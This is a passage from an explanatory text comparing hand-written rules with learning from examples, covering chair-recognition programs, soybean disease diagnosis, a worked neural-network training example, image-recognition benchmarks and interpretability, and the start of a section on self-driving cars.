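With a back that scores 0.8, the counter stool's score rises from 0.49 to about 0.90. Oddly, the formula gives an object with even a very poor back a higher score as a straight-back chair than it had as a conventional chair. Woods and colleagues mention that a practical system might ignore backs that score below some threshold, such as 0.7.

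### Objects that could be chairs

Stark and Bowyer tested the program on 101 objects, which their designers had labelled "chair" or "not a chair" by intuition. It accepted 37 of the 38 chairs. It missed the other because it couldn't find one continuous surface of the right size to sit on. But it also accepted 17 of the 63 objects labelled "not a chair", so it agreed with the designers on 83 of the 101. One of the 17 was a trash can, which has a flat, stable surface at a reasonable height when turned upside down.

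Stark and Bowyer then extended the definitions to other furniture. *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* (1992) reports that the results for more than 250 objects largely agreed with people's judgements. The biggest disagreements again came from objects that people could use as a given kind of furniture in some unusual position but wouldn't call by that name.

It is debatable whether these are errors. The program tests whether somebody could use the object as a chair, and somebody could use the trash can as one. The designers were asking what people would call the object. Tightening the ranges would not resolve this difference, because plenty of real chairs have the same height and area as an upturned bin. A rule that only counted objects standing the right way up would exclude the bin, but the right way up depends on what the object was made for, which a surface description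 doesn't include.

The definition did generalise well in another respect. It had no stored chairs, so every chair it accepted was new to it, and the group later covered dishes by adding just one more kind of test, for enclosure. But it could not start from an ordinary picture. In 1995, Woods and colleagues wrote that extracting accurate shapes from normal images was beyond the state of the art. Range cameras, which record the distance to each point, did better, but they show only the side of the object that faces them. *Function from visual analysis and physical interaction* (Sutton, Stark and Bowyer, 1998) describes a later version that also plans how to interact physically with an object.

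### Letting examples set the numbers

Stark and Bowyer took their limits from ergonomic research, and the group then adjusted the ranges by hand until the program did well on a large set of example shapes, so even this written definition depended partly on examples. Woods and colleagues used a second program, Omlet, to make the adjustments. People still chose the tests and how to combine their scores, while Omlet set the four numbers for each graded test.

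Each training example paired an object with the overall score it should get. Omlet computed a score from its current ranges, compared it with the desired score, and divided the difference among the tests. Suppose two groups of tests score 0.612 and 0.571, which multiply to 0.35, but the desired score is 0.6. Raising both by 0.183 gives targets of 0.795 and 0.754, which multiply to about 0.6. On each of 1,000 passes, Omlet moved part of the way towards such targets, shifting the sloping sides of every range to fit them as closely as it could. It learned the ranges for conventional chairs first and froze them before learning those for backs and then arms. Otherwise it could not have determined whether a wrong score for an armchair came from the seat or the arms.

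The first trial used 78 labelled cases of conventional chairs, with scores that Gruff had calculated from its hand-set ranges. Omlet recovered those ranges almost exactly. For height, it found 0.275, 0.400002, 0.6 and 1.10009. The average gap between its scores and the target scores generally shrank as examples were added, and was about 0.01 with more than 20 examples. This gap doesn't show how many objects the program put in the wrong category.

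The result shows that a few dozen examples can replace hand-tuning when people have already supplied everything except a handful of numbers. But the labels came from a rule of exactly the form being learned, which makes the result less impressive. Conventional chairs also had only three graded tests. Cups had 17, and their average error was about 0.08 with 77 training examples and 0.023 with 199.

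Omlet's accuracy also depended heavily on which examples it was trained on. With 37 clear examples of chairs, its average error on the one example held back was 0.0001, compared with 0.187 with 37 poor examples. A poor chair could have a low score because of its height, its area or both, and the label doesn't show which.

In a harder trial, 32 students rated 37 real objects on how well they could serve as chairs. The upturned trash can got about 0.5, so the students partly agreed with Gruff when asked about use instead of names. The researchers trained Omlet on 36 objects at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Its scores for conventional chairs differed from the students' average by about 0.07, while the students' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.12. The errors for straight-back chairs and armchairs were below 0.01, but nearly all of those objects had scores close to 1,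 so a program that always gave 0.99 would have done about as well.

### A contest over soybeans

In the first trial, Omlet could at best match its designers, because their ranges supplied the right answers. A fairer contest needs an outside standard. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky ran such a contest in 1980 on the diagnosis of soybean diseases, and their work grew into PLANT/ds, an expert system at the University of Illinois. Stefik (1982) explains that people called such systems "knowledge based" because their performance depends critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use.

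PLANT/ds had two separate sets of rules. For one, the team wrote down how plant pathologists described their own reasoning. For the other, a program worked from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, published examples of both in 1983. The experts' rule for powdery mildew comes to this:

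evidence = 0.8 × (average of the main signs) + 0.2 × (average of the supporting signs)

The main signs are that it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on their upper surface. The supporting signs are below-normal rainfall and a temperature that is normal or higher. Each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A plant with all three main signs in a month of normal rain and temperature scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the mildew is on the lower surface instead, the score falls to about 0.63, just below the 0.65 minimum for a diagnosis, and the diagnosis becomes downy mildew, which grows on the underside of leaves.

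The learned rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, and a plant can qualify through either:

- The plant stand and plant height are normal, rainfall is normal or higher, the damage is minor, the leaf spots have no yellow halos, and the seeds are abnormal and discoloured but of normal size.
- The leaves are normal, and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size.

The second alternative does not mention discoloured seeds, though the disease is named after them and a pathologist would be very unlikely to omit them. The program could omit them because it searched for conditions that fitted the cases of this disease and none of the others. Among the cases it had, normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size were enough.

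The team tried both sets on 340 test cases. When several diseases had similar scores, PLANT/ds listed them all.

| Result on 340 cases | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules put the wrong disease first, or gave no diagnosis, in about 96 cases, compared with about 8 for the learned rules. The experts' rules rarely left out the right disease altogether, but they were poor at distinguishing it from other plausible diseases.

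Part of this weakness may come from how the team wrote the rules. It assumed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and used them throughout, so a sign that nearly settles a diagnosis counted no more than any other main sign. The pathologists may have known that some main signs matter more but had no convenient way to express it. The test also measured agreement with pathologists' diagnoses, and the learned rules came from diagnoses of the same kind. So the gap at least partly reflects a difference between how pathologists diagnose and how they say they do, as Polanyi would have expected.

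People contributed a great deal to both sets of rules. Specialists decided what to record about each plant and chose properties that a grower could judge reliably in the field, so no program had to find a yellow halo in a photograph. The learned rules were also readable if-then rules, so the experiment compared two sources of rules and did not test whether written rules are worse than some other kind of program. Michalski and colleagues chose the minimum scores and the formulas for combining evidence by experiment, separately for each set. If they used the test cases for this, both sets of rules look somewhat better than they are.

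Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried around 1990 to repeat the evaluation of the experts' rules with data from a public archive, but could not reproduce the published results, even for simple rules. Bloedorn (1992) passed on her letters and notes in *Soybean data explanation*. Edwards found 144 cases recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped "yes" and "no", and 39 with a colour recorded for a canker that was absent. She concluded that her version of the data differed from the one used in the published evaluation. In her own analysis, the experts' rules included the right disease about 83 per cent of the time, averaged over the diseases, and correcting the contradictions hardly changed this. Mooney (1990) also reports that several versions of the soybean data were in circulation.

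The learned result has better support. The notes to the *Large Soybean Database* (1988) record that a different learning method, trained on 290 cases, got 97.1 per cent of 340 test cases right. Nine of the fifteen diseases had only ten training cases each. The notes also cite work on why these data are highly predictable, so soybeans were probably an easy subject for learning. The evidence that learning did well here seems solid, but the size of its lead over the experts is uncertain.

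### The bottleneck

To build an expert system, a programmer known as a knowledge engineer usually interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules for the system's knowledge base. The engineer often didn't understand the specialist's jargon, and the specialist didn't know what form the program needed. Specialists also relied on tacit knowledge, which they couldn't easily put into words. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues called the construction of the knowledge base the "major bottleneck" in developing any AI system. They observed that experts are better at giving good examples and counterexamples than at stating rules.

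Much of the work of writing rules goes into exceptions. In the soybean project, mould on the seeds is an important sign of downy mildew in September and October but makes no difference in other months. The team had to add a special kind of condition to its rule language to express this. The downy mildew rule also weights the month itself, giving July and August a weight of 1, June and September 0.8, October 0.7 and the rest of the year 0.1. Each refinement is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it first and then check it against the others.

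Counts from AQ15, a program that learned medical rules from patients' records, suggest how many exceptions there can be. The program wrote each rule as one or more lists of conditions, like the two alternatives for purple seed stain, and added lists until they covered every training case. The researchers then kept only the list that covered the most patients for each diagnosis. If a patient fitted none of these lists, they assigned the diagnosis whose list was the closest match.

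| Medical question | All lists | Accuracy | Main lists only | Accuracy | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from lymph-system images | 12 | 81% | 4 | 82% | 85% (estimate) |
| Return of breast cancer | 41 | 60% | 2 | 68% | 64% |
| Site of a primary tumour | 104 | 39% | 20 | 29% | 42% |

For breast cancer, AQ15 classified new patients more accurately without 39 of its 41 lists, which described quirks of particular patients. For tumours, dropping the rarer lists lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, even though each list covered only about two patients on average. Nobody could tell from the lists themselves which exceptions were real. A person who writes rules has the same difficulty whenever an odd case turns up, because it may be the first of many or a fluke. With AQ15, testing the rules on the 30 per cent of patients it had not learned from could at least show which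 it was.

A credible set of rules can be useless if it leaves out exceptions. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, tested rules that a colleague had drawn from the biological literature. One set was for recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. It required several exact sequences of letters at fixed positions and rejected all 53 real promoters in the test. Another set, of 23 rules, was for finding the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. It classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly, but about half the examples contained no boundary, and it recognised 40 per cent of one kind of boundary and only 3 per cent of the other.

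Experts can try to fix the rules by loosening them and adding more, but a larger set is harder to write and maintain. Towell and Shavlik warn that a reasonably complete set may run to thousands of interacting rules, and that as the interactions multiply, it becomes hard to predict everything that editing one rule will change.

They still found a use for the promoter rules. They translated them into a neural network that at first gave the same answers as the rules, then trained it on labelled sequences. In almost every comparison, the trained network did significantly better on new sequences than six methods that learned from examples alone. The biologists had identified roughly the right places to look, but they were wrong to require exact matches. As with Omlet, training on examples corrected the numbers in a structure that people had supplied.

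### When a written rule is enough

Hand-written rules remain the right tool for many tasks. For example, an income tax might charge nothing on the first 10,000, 20 per cent on the next 30,000 and 40 per cent on anything above that. Someone who earns 45,000 would owe 6,000 + 2,000 = 8,000. A programmer can write this in three lines. A program trained on thousands of old tax returns might come close, but taxpayers need the exact amount. If the legislature raises the tax-free amount to 12,000, the programmer changes one number, but the old returns of everyone who earned more than 10,000 now show the wrong tax.

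Checking whether a chess move is legal is similar, though it takes more rules. A bishop moves diagonally, may not jump over other pieces, and may not move if that would expose its own king to attack. Castling depends on whether the king and the rook have moved before, so the program also has to keep a record of the game. The programmer needs examples of chess games only to test the program for errors.

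Written rules determine whether a tax bill is correct or a chess move is legal. If experts' habits differ from those rules, the experts are wrong. But the only standard for what counts as a chair is how people use the word, so a definition that doesn't match their usage is wrong.

The exceptions in a tax code are also finite and already listed. The code may be far longer than the soybean rules, but its length does not create the same kind of bottleneck, because programmers can work from the published text instead of trying to draw unspoken knowledge out of a specialist.

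The facts also come in the terms the rules use. The tax program receives an income as a number, and the chess program receives the position as a list of pieces and squares. A photograph of the board would raise the same difficulty as the red light in the car's camera image.

A written rule can rest on well-established science instead of a statute. Gruff's stability test, a written rule about centres of mass, works because mechanics determines when an object will tip over. Woods and colleagues left that test unchanged and trained only the graded ranges, which depended on what people find comfortable or would accept as a seat.

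Many jobs need both written rules and learning from examples. Samuel's checkers program combined them, since the rules of the game determine which moves are allowed but not which are good. A tax return can raise the same problem. Calculating the tax on a given profit is arithmetic, but someone must first judge whether a chair in somebody's spare bedroom counts as a business expense, which may depend on how they use the room.

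## How training on photographs produces a chair recogniser

Stark and Bowyer's program could apply its rule for chairs only after someone had listed every flat face of the object. A neural network starts from the photograph. Training sets the numbers it uses in its calculations, including those that turn pixels into evidence of a back or a seat.

### From pixels to a score

A photograph of a dark wooden chair against a pale wall, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, has three colour values for each pixel. The network therefore receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually between 0 and 255.

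The first layer of the network works on small patches of the image. To keep the sums short, suppose the photograph is black and white and a patch is three pixels wide and three high. One patch lies across the left edge of a chair leg. Its left column shows the wall, with a brightness of 200, its right column shows the leg, with a brightness of 50, and its middle column is a blur of the two at 120. A unit in the first layer multiplies each of the nine brightnesses by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are 1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right, the sum is

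3 × 200 + 3 × 0 − 3 × 50 = 450

On bare wall, the two sides cancel and the sum is 0. At the right edge of the leg, where dark changes to light, the sum is −450, and the unit replaces it with 0. The unit therefore produces a large number only where light changes to dark from left to right. The network applies the same nine weights at every position, which gives a map of these edges in the photograph. Units with different weights give maps of other patterns.

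The second layer does to these maps what the first did to the pixels. One of its units might add up edges that lie one above another, so that its output is high along the side of an upright post. Further layers combine these outputs into larger arrangements. The last layer multiplies the final set of features by weights and adds them up into a score, *z*, for "chair". If the only answers are "chair" and "not a chair", the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

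*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The nine weights above are made up for this example. In a real network, training sets the weights in this layer and every later one.

### One update by hand

The last layer is small enough to train on paper. Suppose it receives only two features. The first, *x*₁, measures how strongly the photograph shows something like an upright back, and the second, *x*₂, does the same for a flat surface. The score is

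*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

where *b*, the bias, is a parameter that doesn't depend on the features. All three parameters start at zero. The first photograph, with the label "chair", has the features (1, 0.5). Its score is 0, so the classifier gives a probability of 0.5.

Training needs a measure of how bad that answer is. The one-line furniture sorter counted mistakes, but a small change in a weight usually leaves the count of mistakes where it was, so the count gives no hint about which way to move. Networks use a smooth measure instead, called the loss. The usual one for this kind of task is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

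loss = −ln *p* for a chair, and −ln(1 − *p*) for anything else

The loss is 0.69 when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5. It falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1, and becomes very large as it approaches 0.

The next step is to find the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would change as that parameter increased. Together these slopes make up the gradient. If *y* is 1 for a chair and 0 for anything else, calculus gives a short formula:

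slope for *w*ⱼ = (*p* − *y*) × *x*ⱼ

The slope for the bias is *p* − *y*. For the first photograph, the slopes are (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 for the first weight, (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25 for the second, and −0.5 for the bias. A negative slope means that raising the parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.25 and the bias becomes 0.5. The new score for the same chair is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.125, which gives a probability of about 0.75 and a loss of 0.28.

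The classifier has trained on only one example, a chair, and it gives nearly everything a high probability of being a chair. It gives a table with the features (0, 1) a probability of 0.68. The next table in the text shows how the parameters change over three more updates, which alternate between the two photographs.

| Update on | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *b* | *p* for the chair | *p* for the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
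| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The chair | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| The table | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| The chair again | 0.97 | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| The table again | 0.97 | −0.72 | −0.23 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Each update partly undoes the one before, but the two probabilities move apart. The weight for a flat surface ends up negative, although every chair has a flat surface to sit on, because the table had more flat surface than the chair and the weights reflect only how the labelled examples differ.

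The same calculation works for weights in earlier layers. Suppose the value of *x*₁ depends partly on an edge map with the value 0.8, through an inner weight *v*. A small increase in *v* raises *x*₁ by 0.8 times as much, and the score rises by *w*₁ times the increase in *x*₁. Just after the first update, when *w*₁ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.75, the slope for *v* is about −0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, so a step on the same photograph would raise *v* by about 0.1. This procedure, called backpropagation, works backwards from the loss through the layers and finds every slope in one sweep. The local search for a furniture cut-off had to try each change to see whether it helped. Doing that here would take a separate run of the network for each of its millions of parameters.

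The example also shows why programmers start the weights at small random values rather than all at zero. If *w*₁ were still zero, the slope for *v* would be zero too, and the inner weight would not change.

### Why nobody has to define a chair

A classifier of this kind has no list of conditions that a chair must meet. Suppose that training has produced eight features that chairs tend to have, each with a weight of 0.7, and a bias of −3. Each feature that is present multiplies the odds of "chair" by e^0.7, or about two. These are the probabilities for five objects, with invented counts of features:

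| Object | Features present | Score | Probability of "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | 8 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| Office chair on a single column | 7 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Dining chair with its back snapped off | 6 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Beanbag | 4 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Bar stool with a low back | 7 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

None of the eight features is strong evidence on its own, and none is required. The office chair's missing legs lower its score slightly, but it still easily qualifies as a chair. Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance allows for this kind of rule, but here nobody had to find the features or decide how much each one counts.

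The network still classifies the bar stool as a chair, although most people would call it a stool. If the training set contains enough bar stools, the network can develop another unit that responds to a high seat with a bar for the feet. With a weight of −3, this unit lowers the stool's score to 0.25. The other four objects keep their scores because the unit outputs zero for them, whereas changing one word of the written definition had wrongly included car seats. However, a network with millions of spare parameters can also learn a labeller's mistake as if it were a real exception.

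Nobody has to settle the beanbag either. Suppose that six labellers out of ten call it a chair. The average loss on those ten labels is

−0.6 × ln *p* − 0.4 × ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* is 0.6. So the probability that minimises the loss is the share of labellers who said "chair", and the people who disagreed never had to agree on a boundary.

### From designed features to learned ones

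All this assumes that the features are good. For years people designed them by hand and used training only for the step from features to label. One well-known method, SIFT, summarises the directions of the edges around selected points in an image. The ImageNet contest tested such programs on photographs from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it got a photograph wrong if none matched the label.

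Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the 2012 contest with a network, later known as AlexNet, that learned its features from the pixels. It failed on 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, while the second-best entry, which relied on designed features, failed on 26.2 per cent. On the images from the 2010 contest, a similar network failed on 17.0 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for a method based on SIFT.

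Both sides in this contest learned from labelled photographs, but the losing side still relied on features designed by people, while the network learned its own. The result is therefore evidence about learned features, not about training in general. The network's first layer had 96 patterns, each 11 by 11 pixels with three colours, and training determined all 363 weights in each pattern. The entries also differed in other ways, including size, so the learned features may not explain the whole gap.

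Later networks improved a good deal on AlexNet. *MAPS* (2026) lists the accuracy of 20 networks on ImageNet's validation photographs when only the first guess counts. AlexNet gets 56.5 per cent and a newer design, ConvNeXt-Base, gets 84.1 per cent. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GoogLeNet, also on the list, gets 69.8 per cent with 6.6 million parameters, about a ninth of AlexNet's 61.1 million.

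*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines learned features one at a time in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Early layers of the network contain units for edges, and slightly later ones contain units for curves. A curve unit gets its input mainly from simpler line and curve units in earlier layers. The weights connecting it to a simpler unit for the same direction form a five-by-five grid, with the positive weights lying along a curve. At each point along that curve, the unit adds evidence of a short piece of line running the right way and subtracts evidence of pieces running the opposite way.

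Further on in the network, researchers found a unit that responds to cars. It takes input from units for windows and wheels, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its patch and wheels in the lower part. A person might well describe a car the same way, but the network learned this arrangement in training, without anyone writing it in.

Other features would probably not have occurred to anyone, even a furniture expert asked to describe chairs. One family of units responds to places with fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other. Olah and colleagues were puzzled at first, then realised that such places often mark the outline of an object in front of a blurred background.

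Researchers can easily give a unit a name that fits only some of what it does, and some doubt that most units have a clear meaning or suspect that networks rely mainly on texture. Olah and colleagues checked in several ways whether the curve units really detect curves. They computed the image that would make a unit respond most strongly, and it was full of curves. They also looked at which photographs the unit responded to, tested it with artificial curves, and rotated photographs until its response faded and that of its neighbour, for the next angle, rose. Together these checks make a strong case that the units detect curves, but Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence of the same features in other networks was anecdotal.

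Another method tests whole layers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) describes training a simple classifier, much like the two-feature one above, on the outputs of each layer in turn. If the classifier can name the object from a layer's outputs, the category is easy to read from that layer. Across three sets of photographs, one of them all food, the classifier's accuracy rose gradually with depth in most networks. In a network called iGPT, it fell again from about halfway through. iGPT had learned to predict images pixel by pixel, and its later layers probably turn what the middle layers computed back into pixels. Stacking layers is therefore not enough to produce object categories, because what the features represent depends on what the training rewarded.

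### What current systems do with everyday objects

As late as 2015, Fouhey, Wang and Gupta wrote in *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances* that "we cannot even build a chair detector yet", though they trained a network to mark surfaces that a person could sit on. Image recognisers now routinely name common objects in clear photographs, and their remaining errors have become hard to measure because so many of the labels used to check them are wrong.

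In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems on 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 categories, first with the original labels and then with labels that trained annotators had redone. Under the new labels, an answer counts as right if it names any labelled object in the picture.

| System | Original labels | New labels | One object, original label rejected |
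|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, a general model with open weights | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |

The last column covers 1,894 photographs, each showing a single object, whose original label the annotators had rejected. EVA-02, the best system overall, did worse than the general models on these photographs, presumably because it had learned the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes. On nearly 6 per cent of all the photographs, its answer matched the original label but was wrong according to the new ones. The general models in the study are no longer the newest, so their scores probably understate what such models can do now.

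The same group later relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues report that about 12 per cent of the original labels were incorrect, including "pier" for a suspension bridge. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent showed no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

The annotators had planned to write the guidelines before applying them, but questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They revised their definitions and category names throughout the project. Training had spared the programmers from defining a chair, but the people who labelled the photographs still had to decide what counted as one, one photograph at a time. On a set of hard photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators,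 they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

Most of these tests use a fixed list of categories, but newer systems can look for whatever a user names. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) describes the basic method, as used in a model called CLIP. One network turns images into lists of numbers and another does the same for text, and training makes the lists similar when a picture and words match. To classify a photograph, the program compares the photograph's list with the lists for "chair", "table" and any other words, and picks the closest. CLIP scored 68.4 per cent on ImageNet this way without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

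SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, also finds where the objects are. Given a short phrase such as "striped cat" and a photograph, it outlines every object that fits. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the task into two probabilities:

P(this object fits the phrase) = P(the phrase fits something in the image) × P(this object fits, given that something does)

The first depends on the whole scene and the second on one part of it, and a separate component of the network computes each.

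On a test with a very wide range of phrases, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. The score is the product of two others. The first, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the system judges whether the named thing is in the picture. People got 0.94 and SAM 3 about 0.82. The second measures how well the outlines match, and people got 77 while SAM 3 got about 66. People fall short of 100 partly because they disagree, for instance over whether "mirror" includes the frame.

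Carion and colleagues improved training by adding phrases that almost fitted each picture, much as the table in the worked example corrected a classifier trained only on a chair. With 30 of these near misses per picture instead of none, the score for detecting whether something was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68 in a shorter training run.

They also had trouble with the averaging that handled the beanbag. If half the labellers take a phrase one way and half another, the loss is lowest when the network gives each reading a probability of 50 per cent. That is reasonable for a single yes-or-no answer, but a user who asked for outlines gets two conflicting sets. The researchers added a component with two alternative outputs. For each training example, they adjusted only the output with the lower loss, so that each could specialise in one reading, and another small classifier chose between them.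 This reduced overlapping outlines by 15 per cent.

SAM 3 makes more errors outside ordinary photographs. Carion and colleagues list types of aircraft, medical terms and thermal images among its weaknesses. Its average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 56.4 out of 100 on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports 11.7 on the same kind of score for aerial photographs. Telling the system which categories were present raised the score only to 13.1, so most of the difficulty was in matching words to objects as they look from the air.

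A recogniser can be about as accurate on rare categories as on common ones. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) reports an average precision of 50.9 for the rare categories in a large collection of everyday images and 50.8 for the common ones.

General models can now do some of this work without a specialised network. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to put a box around each object that matched a description, then give coordinates of points for a curve around it. Ordinary code filled in the curve and drew the result over the photograph, and the model corrected it over several rounds. This worked even for questions such as which container somebody would probably use next to pour hot water for tea.

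On 200 such questions, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones was 71.5 per cent of their combined area. When the same model sent simple phrases to SAM 3 instead, the figure was 62.0 per cent. On a larger set of 779 questions, the model scored 65.8 per cent on its own and 63.2 per cent with SAM 3, while an older Gemini model working with SAM 3 scored 72.1 per cent.

Harder visual tasks now separate the leading models. *AdaLoop* (2026) covers 24 kinds of puzzle that involve matching shapes, counting points, completing jigsaws and folding. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.6 per cent correctly, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3 per cent. On puzzles outside the benchmark's training distribution, the scores fell to 80.6, 73.0 and 48.7 per cent. Recognising a chair does not require such precise comparison, and a system can be very good at one task and mediocre at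 the other.

### A rule that nobody can read

SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters. Someone who read one a second, day and night, would need about 27 years to read them all, and would still not know how it recognises a chair, because hardly any of the numbers mean anything on their own. The weight of 0.5 in the worked example made sense only because the feature it multiplied had a description, "something like an upright back", and nobody supplies such descriptions for the features in a trained network.

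In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares this to a program whose variables have names such as "is_wheel", "is_window" and "is_car" but whose definitions are all question marks. To fill them in, a reader has to understand the weights, which make sense only to someone who understands the units they connect.

Many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 different connections. Even when a unit responds only to cars, as one in InceptionV1 does, the network spreads its evidence over several units in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves units, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can usually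 separate them again.

With enough work, researchers can still recover parts of the rule. Olah and colleagues understood the curve units well enough to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and their version behaved much like the original. This turned a learned feature back into a written rule, but the feature was one of the simplest in a fairly small network, and they had first spent thousands of hours studying individual units.

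In Hamdi's method, the model produces intermediate boxes and points that anyone can inspect. These show what the model outlined, but not why it classified that object as a chair.

People therefore have to test a learned recogniser to know whether to trust it, and a test covers only the cases in it. Anyone who wondered whether Stark and Bowyer's program would accept a seat 1.2 metres high could look up its height range, see that it ended at 1.1 metres, and know the answer for every such seat. With a network, they would have to collect photographs of very high seats and try them.

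## Driving by written rules and by learning from drivers

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. A driver making the turn responds to so many things at once that Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine anyone finding the rules behind it. Alphabet's Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars on city streets in Las Vegas, Dallas, Denver and many other places (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). But Levy and Murnane were writing about rules, and engineers have since found other ways to make a car drive itself.

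A car can follow its written rules and still drive badly. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how people and robots interact, told Quanta Magazine that in San Francisco she often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car was following its programmers' instruction to avoid moving objects. Sadigh said most people would say they want such a car to avoid collisions, but they also want other things. Very cautious cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Programmers who try to list every preference always leave some out.

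### The easy and hard parts of a left turn

Some driving rules are easy to write into a program. The program can compare the car's speed with the limit and slow the car down if it is going too fast. At a stop sign, it can brake to a halt before the line.

Even a left turn looks manageable on paper. The US Federal Highway Administration divided a left turn at a yellow light into five segments: approach, deceleration, decision to proceed, intersection entry and execution of the turn. Most of these are a matter of speed and steering. The decision to proceed is harder, though a programmer could start with a simple rule. If an oncoming car is *d* metres away and travelling at *v* metres per second, and the turn takes *t* seconds, then turn only if

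*d* / *v* > *t* + a safety margin

Suppose the turn takes five seconds and the margin is two seconds. A car 90 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second, will arrive in six seconds, so the program waits. At 120 metres, it would arrive in eight seconds, so the program turns.

To apply the rule, the program needs *d* and *v*, so it must first find the oncoming car in its sensor data. It must also tell a car from a plastic bag, which is the same kind of problem as telling a chair from a table. Once it has found the car, it has an advantage over people. Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* reports that people are poor at judging the speed and distance of something coming straight at them, while machines do this easily. It also reports that machines are not expert at working out what other people intend.

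The other driver's intentions matter because *d* / *v* predicts his arrival time only if he keeps the same speed. He might speed up to catch the light, or slow down to turn off. A larger margin protects against his speeding up, but in steady traffic it can leave the car waiting indefinitely. *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers*, a blog post from when Waymo still rarely ran its vans without a safety driver, describes neighbours in Chandler, Arizona, who were fed up with vans that hesitated at one such turn. Some told a reporter that they hated the vans.

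Other drivers also respond to what the car does. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) reports that some people had pulled out in front of cars with automatic emergency braking because they knew the cars would stop. A rule that the car must always give way encourages this. Drivers settle such conflicts partly by signalling to each other. Quanta Magazine describes self-driving cars that developed their own signal at four-way stops, backing up slightly to let a human driver go first.

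### Copying a human driver

Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded human actions. Each example pairs what the car's sensors recorded at one moment with what the driver did, such as how far they turned the steering wheel. Drivers therefore don't have to put their tacit knowledge into words.

ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described in 1989, was an early system of this kind. It was a small neural network that took a coarse camera image of the road and readings from a range finder, and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau first trained it on computer-generated pictures of roads. Later versions trained in the vehicle while a person drove.

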